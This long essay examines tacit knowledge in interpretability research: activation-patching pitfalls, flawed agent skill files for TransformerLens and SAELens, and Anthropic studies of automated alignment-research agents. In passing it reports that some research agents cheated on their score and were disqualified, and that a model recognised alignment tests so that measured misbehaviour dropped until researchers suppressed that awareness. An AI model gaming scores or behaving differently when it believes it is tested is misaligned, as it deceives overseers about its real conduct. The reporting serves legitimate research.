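For a while, researchers learned this from one another, much as laser builders had. A researcher who had helped trace how a small model completes Python documentation explained the AND and OR cases when somebody asked which direction was better. That researcher taught breaking as the default because it had worked more often, but advised checking both and noted that Nanda's tutorials usually began with restoring. A newcomer's habits could therefore depend on whose tutorial she had read.

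Nanda set out the two cases in 2023 in *How to think about activation patching*, where he called the direction a "surprisingly subtle detail". That July, scholars in MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, received a draft guide called "Everything Activation Patching", as Heimersheim and Nanda mention in the published version. That version came out in April 2024, so the people with mentors had the advice about nine months before the public.

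In between, Zhang and Nanda published the first systematic study of how the details of patching affect its results. They found that papers tended to differ in how they corrupted prompts and measured success. Their experiments only restored components, and they left the comparison with breaking for later work. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) then formalized the rule of thumb. It showed that breaking components can't recover complete OR circuits and restoring them can't recover complete AND circuits, but either method works where the components' effects simply add up.

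Other researchers built patching into software, much as firms turned the laser into a finished product. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a procedure that starts at a model's output and works backwards, overwriting one connection at a time with a corrupted activation to see which ones matter. Users don't have to decide whether to copy corrupted activations into a clean run or clean activations into a corrupted one, because the designers chose the first. Users who don't know about that choice also won't know that, according to the later result, it can make the procedure miss parts of OR circuits.

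Papers still differ on what patching can show, even though the advice has been published. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites both guides as reasons to treat a patching result as evidence about one particular setup. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces patching as a way to make "definitive causal claims". *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) restores clean activations to corrupted runs to find components that it calls "causally necessary", although restoring shows that a component is sufficient. That may only be loose wording, but the guide's readers are supposed to distinguish necessity from sufficiency.

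Practitioners call restoring "denoising" and breaking "noising". In the guide's explanation of why noising fails on an OR circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda twice write "denoising" where it should be "noising". A reader who works through the 0s and 1s will correct this without much trouble, and a capable language model probably would too, but somebody who treats the guide as a list of rules could learn the rule backwards.

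### What the guides leave to judgement

Choosing the corrupted prompt is still largely up to the researcher. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, points out that this prompt "essentially defines the task". Its experiments swap either the letter of the correct option or its content, and each swap tests a different question about the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest small changes for exploration and varied ones for confirming a finished circuit. They also advise readers to consider every way the prompts could differ, which is good advice but impossible to follow completely.

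In the Python study, the researchers wanted to replace words with equivalent ones, so they swapped "param" for "arg". They later found that the model treats "param" specially, even though the two words looked interchangeable to a programmer. No general warning about prompt choice would have included that pair.

The choice of which word to change also matters. When Zhang and Nanda altered the second mention of the giver in the sentence about John and Mary, they missed most of the three heads that write the answer. When they altered the first two names instead, they found all three with almost every version of the method.

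The choice of success measure can also hide heads that matter. An earlier study had found two heads in GPT-2 Small that push the model away from the right answer. Zhang and Nanda flagged a head if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they measured the probability of the correct name, a harmful head had to lower it by at least 0.027 to be flagged. But that probability was only about 0.03 in the corrupted run, so it had almost no room to fall. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022 and was missed. They detected that head when they compared the scores of the two names instead, as in the worked example with John and Mary.

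That comparison can also mislead. In the worked example, a patch that left the model with no preference between the two names scored 0.49, but a patch that damaged the model so badly that it found every word equally likely would score the same. Nanda describes this problem in *How to think about activation patching*. The remedy is to check the two names separately, because a useful head should make "Mary" more likely, while damage may only make "John" less likely.

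Some problems had no good answer when the guides appeared. Nanda wrote in 2023 that he didn't really know what to do about backup heads, which take over when another head is disabled. A year later, Heimersheim and Nanda were less worried, because one study had found that backups replace only about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head usually still shows up. They called harmful heads, which lower the model's performance, an unsolved problem. A circuit that leaves them out can seem to explain all of a model's performance when it contains only half of the helpful parts.

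Neither guide covers whether a circuit is worth finding. By 2025, Nanda counted this kind of circuit analysis among the field's past fads. Researchers would identify the attention heads responsible for a task and then have no useful next step. He still teaches patching as a core technique, but he wants a new circuit to reveal something deeper about the model. A newcomer who followed the guides perfectly in 2025 could have produced a sound result that few experienced researchers wanted.

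### The five kinds of tacit knowledge in interpretability

Collins's five kinds of tacit knowledge fit these examples fairly well.

| Kind | Example from interpretability | How it becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Failed prompts and abandoned experiments that a paper has no room for | Researchers can publish their logs |
| Mismatched salience | A newcomer doesn't ask which way to copy because she hasn't seen that it matters | A mentor notices, or a guide warns her |
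| Ostensive | What a suspicious plot looks like | Nanda posts recordings of himself doing research |
| Unrecognised | Early users of random noise didn't know that it might disrupt the mechanism they were studying | Zhang and Nanda compared it with swapping words |
| Uncognisable | Perhaps the feeling that an anomaly deserves a week of work | Long practice, ideally beside somebody who has the feeling |

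The last row is the doubtful one. Collins notes that some people expect all uncognisable knowledge to turn out to be merely unrecognised, once science can explain how people do what they do. Nanda's account of taste is close to this view, since he treats taste as a set of patterns learned from examples. If he is right, researchers may eventually be able to put more of it into words. But a pattern learned from hundreds of cases may not fit into a rule short enough to be useful.

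### Where the comparison with physics breaks down

Interpretability researchers work in code, so their experiments don't depend on manual skill or physical traits. A written description of a laser could omit the length of a wire, but a program has to contain a value for every setting it uses, even settings its author never considered. With the same model and software, a stranger can run the program and get nearly the same numbers.

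This removes much of the trouble that Collins found with the sapphire crystals, but researchers can still overlook settings inside a program. Heimersheim and Nanda mention that a word's raw score can be misleading, because some components raise the scores of many words at once. TransformerLens reduces this problem by default, by shifting the scores so that they average zero. A researcher might get sensible results for years without knowing why, then move to a library that lacks the default. A written description of her method probably wouldn't mention the setting, though her old program would preserve it.

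Software can also record every command, result and failed attempt. Collins wanted physicists to report how many runs they made before the first success, and interpretability researchers could count theirs with almost no extra work. But even a complete log of actions would leave out the researcher's reasons. It might show that she looked at a plot for ten seconds and moved on, but not whether she was bored or had spotted a familiar error. It also wouldn't show the experiments she rejected before typing anything.

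The laser builders had an easier task in one respect, because they could tell a laser worked when it made the wall smoke. An explanation of a neural network can be wrong even when its plots are clean and its score is high. Nanda wrote in 2025 that he was sure at least one paper he had co-authored in the previous year or two was substantially false.

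## What do the existing instruction files contain, and what do they miss?

Orchestra Research publishes a library of skill files for AI agents that do machine learning research, and two of them cover interpretability. *transformer-lens-interpretability* explains TransformerLens, the library used in the worked example with John and Mary. *Saelens* explains SAELens, a library for training and studying sparse autoencoders. Each folder contains a main file short enough to check line by line, along with longer tutorials and reference documents.

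### What the files specify well

Much of Orchestra Research's TransformerLens file is reference material. To read the attention pattern of layer 3, an agent has to know that the library stores it under the name "pattern", in a table with dimensions for the prompt, the head, the token that attends and the token it attends to. The file lists nine such names with their shapes, along with installation commands, supported models and advice on when to use another library. It also describes common traps. For example, GPT-2 treats "Tim" as one token but splits "Neel" into two, and an agent that saves every activation of a large model may run out of memory.

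The SAELens file adds typical settings and targets. The autoencoder should have 4 to 16 times as many features as the activation has numbers, and fewer than 5% of the features should never activate. The sparsity penalty should increase gradually over the first 500 to 2,000 training steps, because otherwise many features stop activating early on. A one-line instruction to prevent this problem could save a beginner days of work.

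An agent soon finds out whether most of this is right, because a wrong name or shape usually produces an error.

### Checklist items that only name a judgement

Both files also contain checklists, and some of the items are harder to follow than they look.

| Checklist item | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|
| Use inputs that "differ minimally" | Which difference it wants to study |
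| "Choose metric that captures behavior difference" | Whether damage to the model could produce the same score |
| "Identify causal hotspots" | Which bright spots would appear in any model |
| "Identify key circuit components" | What each head does, and whether it has a backup |
| "Validate reconstruction quality" | How much error its purpose allows |

An agent could tick off the hotspots item without learning anything. The file's patching code works on the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads and adds to. The code restores the clean version at one layer and one token at a time, then plots the results as a heatmap. After the last layer, the model computes its next word from the residual stream at the final token alone, so restoring that point brings back the clean answer completely, whatever the model's mechanism. An agent with only the checklist might report this hotspot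 as a finding, though an experienced researcher would ignore it.

The same code omits the two baselines the agent needs to interpret the heatmap. After each patch, it records the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", but it never runs the corrupted prompt without a patch, and it discards the clean run's output. This score difference is usually rescaled so that the unpatched corrupted run is 0 and the clean run is 1. Without those baselines, the agent can see where a patch makes a difference, but not whether it closes 10% or 90% of the gap between the two runs.

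In the next workflow, the agent has to find the attention heads that determine whether the model predicts John or Mary. The code fills a table with each head's direct contribution to that prediction, but the last step is just a comment to identify the top heads. Any coding agent can sort the table, but working out which of the top heads move the name and which are backups is a research problem, and the file gives no further guidance on it.

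### A test that finds the wrong heads

The TransformerLens file's third workflow is for finding induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. If "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" later appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Potter" and makes the model more likely to predict it next.

Orchestra Research's test gives GPT-2 Small three tokens in the pattern A B A. It measures how strongly each head attends from the last A to B and picks the five heads with the highest scores. A head's attention from one token adds up to 1, so the highest possible score is 1.0.

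The flaw is that B is also the token just before the last A, so a head that always attends to the previous token would get a perfect 1.0. Such heads are common in the models people would run this test on, because an induction head usually relies on one in an earlier layer.

A longer pattern separates the two kinds of head. Suppose the model reads a block of 50 random tokens twice, so that the token at position 70 repeats the one at position 20. An induction head at position 70 should attend to position 21, the token right after the earlier occurrence, which is 49 tokens back. A head that only attends to the previous token will attend to position 69. The scores below are for idealized heads.

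| What the head does | Score on A B A | Score at position 70 of the repeated block |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at whatever followed the earlier copy | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Looks one token back | 1.0 | 0 |
| Spreads its attention evenly | 0.33 | 0.014 |

The longer test also gives many positions to average over instead of the short test's single measurement. With either test, the code always returns five heads, even for a model with no induction heads, so it also needs a minimum score.

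The skill registry SkillsCat still listed the file with the A B A test in July 2026. Another collection, Skillshub, distributes a copy, Orchestra Research's *TransformerLens*, with the test unchanged. People who copy this file inherit a mistake without understanding it, just as the laser builders benefited from copying short leads they didn't understand.

The instruction "use a long random block, repeated" would fix the mistake, so this is not a case of tacit knowledge that can't be written down. Anyone who has looked through a model's attention patterns has seen heads that attend to the previous token, so an experienced researcher would probably think of them on reading the test and be suspicious of it. An agent might think of them too, but the file doesn't prompt it to, because this is the only one of the three workflows without a checklist. The code also runs without errors and returns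 a plausible list, some of which may be correct.

The SAELens file has a weaker example of its own. To find out what activates a feature, the code tries it on four short sentences about a scientist, chocolate cake, computer code and Paris. The training example in the same file creates 6,144 features, and the target is 50 to 200 active features per token, so an average feature is active on 0.8% to 3.3% of tokens. The four sentences contain about 20 tokens. If activity were spread evenly, the feature would have a 52% to 85% chance of never activating on them. In that case, the agent would get four zeros and learn very little. Searching a large collection of text for the passages that activate the feature most strongly works much better. Orchestra Research does direct the agent to Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, but not as part of this workflow.

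### Prompt lengths and leftover hooks

The patching example compares "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the city of". The code copies each activation to the same position in the other prompt, so both prompts need the same number of tokens. If the corrupted prompt is shorter, the program stops with an error, but if it is longer, the program finishes without an error and copies activations to the wrong words.

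The checklist doesn't include comparing token lengths. Counting words isn't enough, because the tokenizer may split one landmark into more tokens than the other. The file's advice about "Neel" is relevant, but it appears much later, under common issues. Even if this pair matches, an agent that uses different landmarks needs to know to check again.

Another entry under common issues contradicts the patching code. A hook is a function that TransformerLens runs at a chosen point inside the model, for example to overwrite an activation. Orchestra Research warns that hooks from one call to "run_with_hooks" remain active during the next, and advises resetting them first. But its patching code calls "run_with_hooks" repeatedly without a reset. If hooks did persist, the patches would accumulate. By the end of the first layer, the code would have restored every token, and every later run would give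 the clean answer.

The patching code is correct and the warning is wrong, because `run_with_hooks` removes its hooks by default when it finishes. Hooks that a user adds in other ways can stay in place, so resetting is still a sensible habit. Following the warning here adds an unnecessary line of code, but an agent that believed the warning might throw out good results.

### How instructions age

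Nous Research distributes the SAELens file with its Hermes agent. Its copy, now at version 1.0.1, includes corrections for a major update to the library. In the updated library, a function that used to return three things returns one, the training settings are in nested groups, and an old remedy for inactive features no longer exists. The corrections are useful, but the problems they fix were fairly easy to notice because the old code would have failed.

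The scientific claims have changed less. The previous version, which survives in a Chinese translation as Orchestra Research's *稀疏自编码器训练*, opens with the same explanation, that single neurons are hard to interpret because the model packs in more features than it has neurons (researchers call this superposition). Version 1.0.1 then states that SAEs "solve this" and that each feature corresponds to an interpretable concept, though a few lines later it cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which human evaluators found only 70% of features interpretable.

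One of the file's targets can also make a poor autoencoder look good. To test an autoencoder, researchers replace the model's activations with the reconstructed ones and see how much worse it predicts the next token. Loss measures how bad the predictions are. The usual score is:

score = (loss with activations set to zero − loss with the SAE) ÷ (loss with activations set to zero − normal loss)

The file's target is 80% to 95%. Suppose the normal loss is 3.0, the loss with the SAE is 3.7, and setting the activations to zero raises it to 10 (all invented figures). The score is 6.3 ÷ 7, or a high 90%, even though the 0.7 rise in loss means that, on a typical token, the model gives the correct token only about half the probability it did without the SAE. The score is high mainly because setting the activations to zero raises the loss so much.

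The SAELens file gives four numerical targets but doesn't mention the doubts researchers have raised about SAEs and how to evaluate them. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs usually made a model predict no better than one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. In the replies, a researcher posting as leogao wrote that this kind of score gives misleadingly big numbers. Nanda thought SAEs could still be useful, but said that the field didn't know how to evaluate their quality.

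Nanda's team later concluded that it had relied too much on such numbers. The team describes in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, how it spent much of 2024 on SAEs and learned little in the first six months about whether they were a path to understanding models. It improved the trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction, but couldn't say what anyone could do with a lower error. It learned much more from practical tasks. The team had expected classifiers built on SAE features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

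SAEs did help the team discover things it hadn't thought to look for. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda calls them pretty great for coming up with unexpected hypotheses. But he says that when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, SAEs work less well than probes and steering vectors, which are fixed sets of numbers that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations. Google DeepMind reduced its work on SAEs for this reason, but did not call them useless.

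The distinction would fit easily into the SAELens file and would change what an agent does. Orchestra Research currently recommends SAELens for analysing safety-relevant features such as deception, so an agent asked to detect deception could reasonably load the file and start on an SAE when a simple probe might work better. The file already includes one exception of this kind, a suggestion to consider other methods for steering a model in production.

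Even the file's opening claim about neurons is now in dispute. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread that evidence and that most neurons have one main job. His colleagues Tigges, Kowal et al. (2026) tested the idea on the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage.

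That 95% comes from a comparison with random text, which is easier than telling apart two passages on similar subjects. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions. testingthewaters (2026) praises the work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether it applies to models with unpublished designs. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, written as part of an Anthropic fellowship. They found that steering models with individual neurons worked about as well as trained methods, but that individual neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

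The SAELens file's opening would be better if it said that researchers disagree and gave a date and source for each view, so that an agent reading the file a year later would know what to check. Replacing the opening with the opposite claim would be premature.

The field's aims have also changed. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had historically tried to understand models fully by breaking them into components and explaining how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so researchers increasingly need to look inside them to catch bad behaviour.

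Lindsey is more optimistic about tools that translate activations into text, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, for example, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. The TransformerLens file was last updated several months before that paper, so it could hardly have included the method. But an agent that takes the file as a guide to the field will practise on a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small without learning that leading teams have largely moved on.

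Outdated code usually produces an error that an agent can see and fix, but an experiment based on an outdated belief about which method is worth using runs to completion, so somebody who follows the field has to notice the problem.

### Files with more of the judgement in them

Some instructions cover more of the research process. *mech-interp*, a skill file by the GitHub user Pranav-Karra-3301, tells the agent to write down its question, its hypothesis and what result would prove the hypothesis wrong before writing any code. Before reporting a finding, the agent should test it on new examples, rule out simpler explanations and check that the effect is large enough to matter. An agent that followed the advice about simpler explanations might have caught the flaw in the A B A test, but it would still have had to think of the right simpler explanation, a head that looks one token back.

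That file also mislabels what its patching test shows. Its steps for finding out what a head does present activation patching as a test of whether the head is necessary, but the code copies clean activations into a corrupted run, which tests whether the head is sufficient. Papers in the field make the same mistake. The file's steps for finding a circuit include a check that disables components, so an agent that followed those steps would run both kinds of test.

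When results don't match expectations, the agent is supposed to ask the user whether to investigate further or try something else. This is sensible, since few agents would know the answer, but it leaves the user to make the decision that Nanda considers central to research taste.

Neither of Orchestra Research's main files includes a useful control: rerunning the analysis on an untrained network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a famous experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent signs of brain activity related to emotion. The error came from running a very large number of statistical tests without correcting for it. Interpretability methods can produce similar false alarms, because probes, SAEs and even methods that intervene on the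 model can yield plausible explanations of an untrained network. An agent that ran the control could distrust any explanation that looked just as good on the random network. The instruction takes one line, and the extra run takes little compute on a small model.

Of the sources here, Google DeepMind's post is the closest to a set of instructions by leading interpretability researchers, although they wrote it for people. It contains no code, but it covers several decisions that the skill files leave open. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or training a probe, and designing something new only when those fail. A simple method worked well for Anthropic's researchers when Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to recognise their alignment tests and its measured rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. They used a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts to suppress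 the model's awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%, while SAEs did no better.

The post also includes a rule for stopping. The team gives open-ended exploration about two weeks, then looks for an objective task that could show whether the insight is real, and moves on if it can't find one. An agent could follow the rule as written, but two weeks suits the pace at which people run experiments, and an agent that runs hundreds overnight would need a different limit. The agent would also need to recognise a good task. Google DeepMind's criterion is whether success on the task would make you believe you had made progress on the real goal. This helps a researcher who already has a sense of what progress looks like.

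## Do agents do better research with detailed instructions?

Gaps in an agent's instructions matter only if they make its research worse. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 made this easier to test by giving agents outcome-gradable problems, on which a program can reliably score success. The problems come from alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Neither is an interpretability problem, but the studies are probably the best evidence so far on how much guidance a research agent needs.

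### Learning from a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers simulate this by training a strong model on examples labeled by a smaller, weaker one, whose labels are often wrong. With a good training method, the strong model outperforms the weak one instead of copying its mistakes.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to a team of agents. The models had about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and in the main task they had to choose the better of two chatbot replies. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

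PGR = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (best attainable − weak teacher)

The best attainable score is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, the best attainable score is 80%, and the student gets 75%. The PGR is then (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

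Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days. In the example above, a PGR of 0.23 corresponds to a student at 64.6%, and 0.97 to one at 79.4%. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Anthropic calls them automated alignment researchers (AARs). Each one ran its own experiments, shared findings and code with the others, and sent its predictions to a server that returned a PGR.

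One of their methods, which scored 0.93, used a technique from interpretability. It trained probes on the strong model's activations and gave more weight to the weak teacher's labels when they matched a probe's predictions.

The comparison with the researchers favours the agents, who could invent new methods and check their score as often as they liked. Some of them also cheated, and the researchers disqualified those entries. Testing the methods on other data is a fairer check. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but worsened results on code.

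### Less structure, but different starting points

Wen and colleagues also compared ways of instructing the agents.

| What they varied | What worked better | What worked worse | Where the result comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A different vague direction for each agent | No directions | Main experiment, with one team of nine for each condition |
| Order of work | No prescribed workflow | A fixed series of steps | Development logs |
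| Detail of the direction | A vague direction | Specific ideas that Claude had written in advance | Development logs |

The vague directions were suggestions such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. The team of agents without directions soon settled on similar ideas, many of them forms of self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. It still reached almost three times the human score. The team with directions kept trying different kinds of methods, improved faster and finished with a higher score.

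Under the fixed workflow, agents had to propose ideas, plan, write code, run a quick test, train in full, analyse the results and start again. Some ideas depend on an assumption that nobody has checked, and agents following the workflow rushed into full training without checking it, while agents without the workflow tested it with a small experiment first. Nanda similarly distinguishes exploring an idea from confirming it, and a single list of steps can't suit both.

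The specific ideas did badly for two reasons. Most clustered around a few approaches, especially self-training, and many that sounded principled didn't work. An agent committed to one of these kept using computing time on it, when it would otherwise have switched after the first bad result. Since Claude wrote these ideas, the result is only weak evidence about how ideas from experienced people would do.

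Wen and colleagues saw the patterns in the development logs across many runs but did not validate them at full scale. In the same logs, agents made better use of one another's findings when they had all of them as local files than when they had to search a database, because they came across useful results they wouldn't have known to search for. A skill file has the same weakness as the database, since an agent opens it only when a task seems to match its description.

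Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed one agent through about 100 experiments over ten weeks as it designed an image-recognition network. Their workflow required it to change one thing at a time, keep the change if the result beat the current best, and otherwise undo it. The agent strongly preferred small, safe changes, and Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this preference to that rule.

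The rule can miss changes that help only in combination. Suppose two changes each lower accuracy by one point but together raise it by three. An agent that follows the rule will undo each change in turn and never try the pair, just as a researcher who restores one component at a time misses an AND circuit. An experienced researcher might know when to make an exception, but this agent followed the rule faithfully. When Safdar and Saadeldin later asked for bolder ideas and listed five examples, it tried versions of all five. This was a single run, so another agent might behave differently.

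### Thirty runs with a human idea and thirty without

Anthropic's second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested ideas from experienced people. It covered ten ways models misbehave, such as deceiving users or agreeing with a user who is wrong (sycophancy). For each one, a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce it in a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and a team stopped after 48 hours or when its scores levelled off.

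The score resembles PGR. For each of three to five public benchmarks, it measures the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closes, and it combines these shares with a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 40% of one gap and 90% of the other scores √(0.4 × 0.9), or 60%, while a method that closes nothing on one benchmark scores zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The winning methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

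Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers spent up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30, covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented these ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

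That result doesn't show that the agents had better judgement, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check for damage and scored above zero. A single trial run might have shown a researcher that a method was too aggressive.

The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scores, some of which were high by luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Anthropic's summary of the study makes the agents' lead look even larger. It reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and researchers closed 20%, but the 85% is an average of the winning methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. The agents' best method was 20% better than the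 best human idea. Chen and colleagues don't treat any of this as a direct comparison.

Their test of guidance is fairer. They started each of 30 new runs from one human idea and compared these with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The instructions told the agents to implement the human idea faithfully, then improve it, and to drop it only if, after a fair try, another idea clearly did better. Both groups could revise their methods and reported the best of many attempts, and the two groups reached similar scores.

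However, the agents without a human idea still had plenty of written help. Before each run, other agents had surveyed the literature and turned each relevant method into a short guide, giving its main insight, when it might work, and a recipe with settings. Agents in both groups could read this survey, and their briefing included a hint on how to improve each benchmark score. The experiment therefore shows that a researcher's idea added nothing detectable to this help. Chen and colleagues note that the experiment doesn't test whether human ideas help at all.

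One likely reason the human ideas made little difference is that they overlapped with what the agents had already read. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both relied on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed one published approach. An idea that departed further from the literature might have made more difference, and Chen and colleagues accept that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

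### Taking away the literature and the forum

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the agents' set-up to see which ones mattered. They ran this test on sycophancy and compared the best score among the first 150 methods.

| Internet access | Literature review | Shared forum | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 29.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |

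Removing the literature review appeared to lower the score the most, by nearly nine points (from 29.4% to 20.7%, both without internet access). Removing the forum, where agents read one another's results, appeared to lower it by about six. But removing internet access seemed to raise the score by six points, probably by chance, and chance variation of that size could also explain the forum's whole effect. Each result comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than these gaps. One can conclude only that written records of earlier work may have helped the agents.

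Restricting the agents had a larger effect. In one sycophancy run, the briefing allowed only ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The agents could build any training data they liked but never closed more than 4.5% of the gap, compared with 26.4% in the unrestricted run. When Chen and colleagues allowed one more technique, in which the model also learns from the predictions of a frozen copy of itself, the figure rose to 18.7%. These are also single runs, but the differences are much bigger. Here, telling the agents to stick to a standard method would have hurt the results far more than leaving out a good suggestion.

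### Why did starting directions help in April but not in August?

In April, agents did better when each had a different starting direction. In August, Chen and colleagues tried something similar on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. They gave each agent in a team of five a different human idea, and compared these teams with teams that shared one idea or had none. They ran each kind of team seven times, and all three kinds did about equally well.

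The researchers also measured how varied the agents' methods were by sorting them into eight families and calculating the entropy of the family distribution over the most recent eleven methods. Entropy is 0 bits when all the methods belong to one family and 3 bits when they are spread evenly over eight. The teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, against 1.5 for those with one shared idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy when ten of the last eleven methods come from the same family.

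So the April directions kept the agents apart, while the August ideas only separated them briefly. Converging may also have done more harm in April, when the undirected agents converged on self-training and did worse than the team that spread out. The August agents had read a survey of the field and often converged on an approach that worked well. Across the ten failures, Chen and colleagues found no link between the variety of a team's ideas and its progress.

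The April result could also be due to luck, because it rests on one team for each condition. The August result is better supported, at least for agents that start with a good literature review. The April result is weaker evidence that vague directions help when agents would otherwise all make the same poor choice. Someone could settle this by repeating the April comparison with several teams and giving half of them a literature review.

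### Skill files on tasks with a checkable answer

Skill files have improved agents' results in tests, which seems at first to contradict the finding that workflows hurt. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks from eight fields, each with human-written skills and a program that checks the result. It compares 18 combinations of model and agent software with and without the skills. With them, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points.

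The difference probably comes from what the instructions contained. The skills that helped most supplied things an agent couldn't easily guess, such as working scripts with sensible default settings, the quirks of a data source or the exact format of an output file. An instruction to plan, write code and then test gives a model no new information. Skills raised the pass rate by 28.8 points in natural science, but by only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics and operations research, fields in which models are already proficient.

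The most comprehensive skills raised the pass rate by only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for compact skills and 21.5 for standard-length ones. These figures compare different tasks, so the gap may exist because harder tasks had longer files. Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 tasks. When Li and colleagues examined such failures, they found files that prescribed one correct but cumbersome procedure, without explaining when to avoid it or offering a simpler alternative.

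The average gain is probably higher than most users would see, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and people had already matched the skills to the tasks. In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this kind of result an upper bound, because in normal use an agent must choose from a library of mostly irrelevant skills. They plan to measure how much this lowers the gain on research tasks from materials science and biology, but had no results as of November 2026.

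Other tests have had mixed results. In *CompMat-Bench* (2026), which covers computational materials science, giving agents less guidance mostly lowered their pass rates and never raised them by more than chance could explain. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that coding agents follow the instruction files developers keep with their software, and so test and explore more, but don't perform significantly better.

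Models also follow bad advice. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) gave them useful and misleading workflows for competition mathematics and online shopping. The useful workflows improved performance, while the misleading ones generally reduced it, and larger models weren't reliably better at resisting them. An agent might therefore run a faulty test, like Orchestra Research's test for induction heads, without questioning it.

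### Files that agents write for themselves

Li and colleagues tested whether agents could write good skill files themselves, so that experts wouldn't need to. They had one agent write skills for a task without solving it, then gave those skills to a fresh agent. The second agent scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than an agent with no skills, depending on the model.

In ten of the twelve attempts that Li and colleagues examined, the second agent also never opened the files. When it did, a mistake in them could make its answer badly wrong. In one task, which was to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan, the agent-written file wrongly stated that the measurements were in millimetres. The second agent ran the accompanying script without checking, and its answer was off by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill warned against making that assumption.

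In *LLM-generated skills work, if you generate them afterwards*, Goedecke argues that an agent should write a skill after doing the task, because an agent that hasn't tried it can only write down its existing assumptions. In his example, he wanted OpenAI's Codex to use a sparse autoencoder to clamp a feature, which means holding it at a high value so that the model keeps returning to one subject. Codex needed many attempts. It found that the activations had to come from about halfway through the model, not from the end, and that 10,000 of them were about a hundred times too few to train on. Goedecke then asked it to write a skill, and a new session with that file got the method working on another model immediately.

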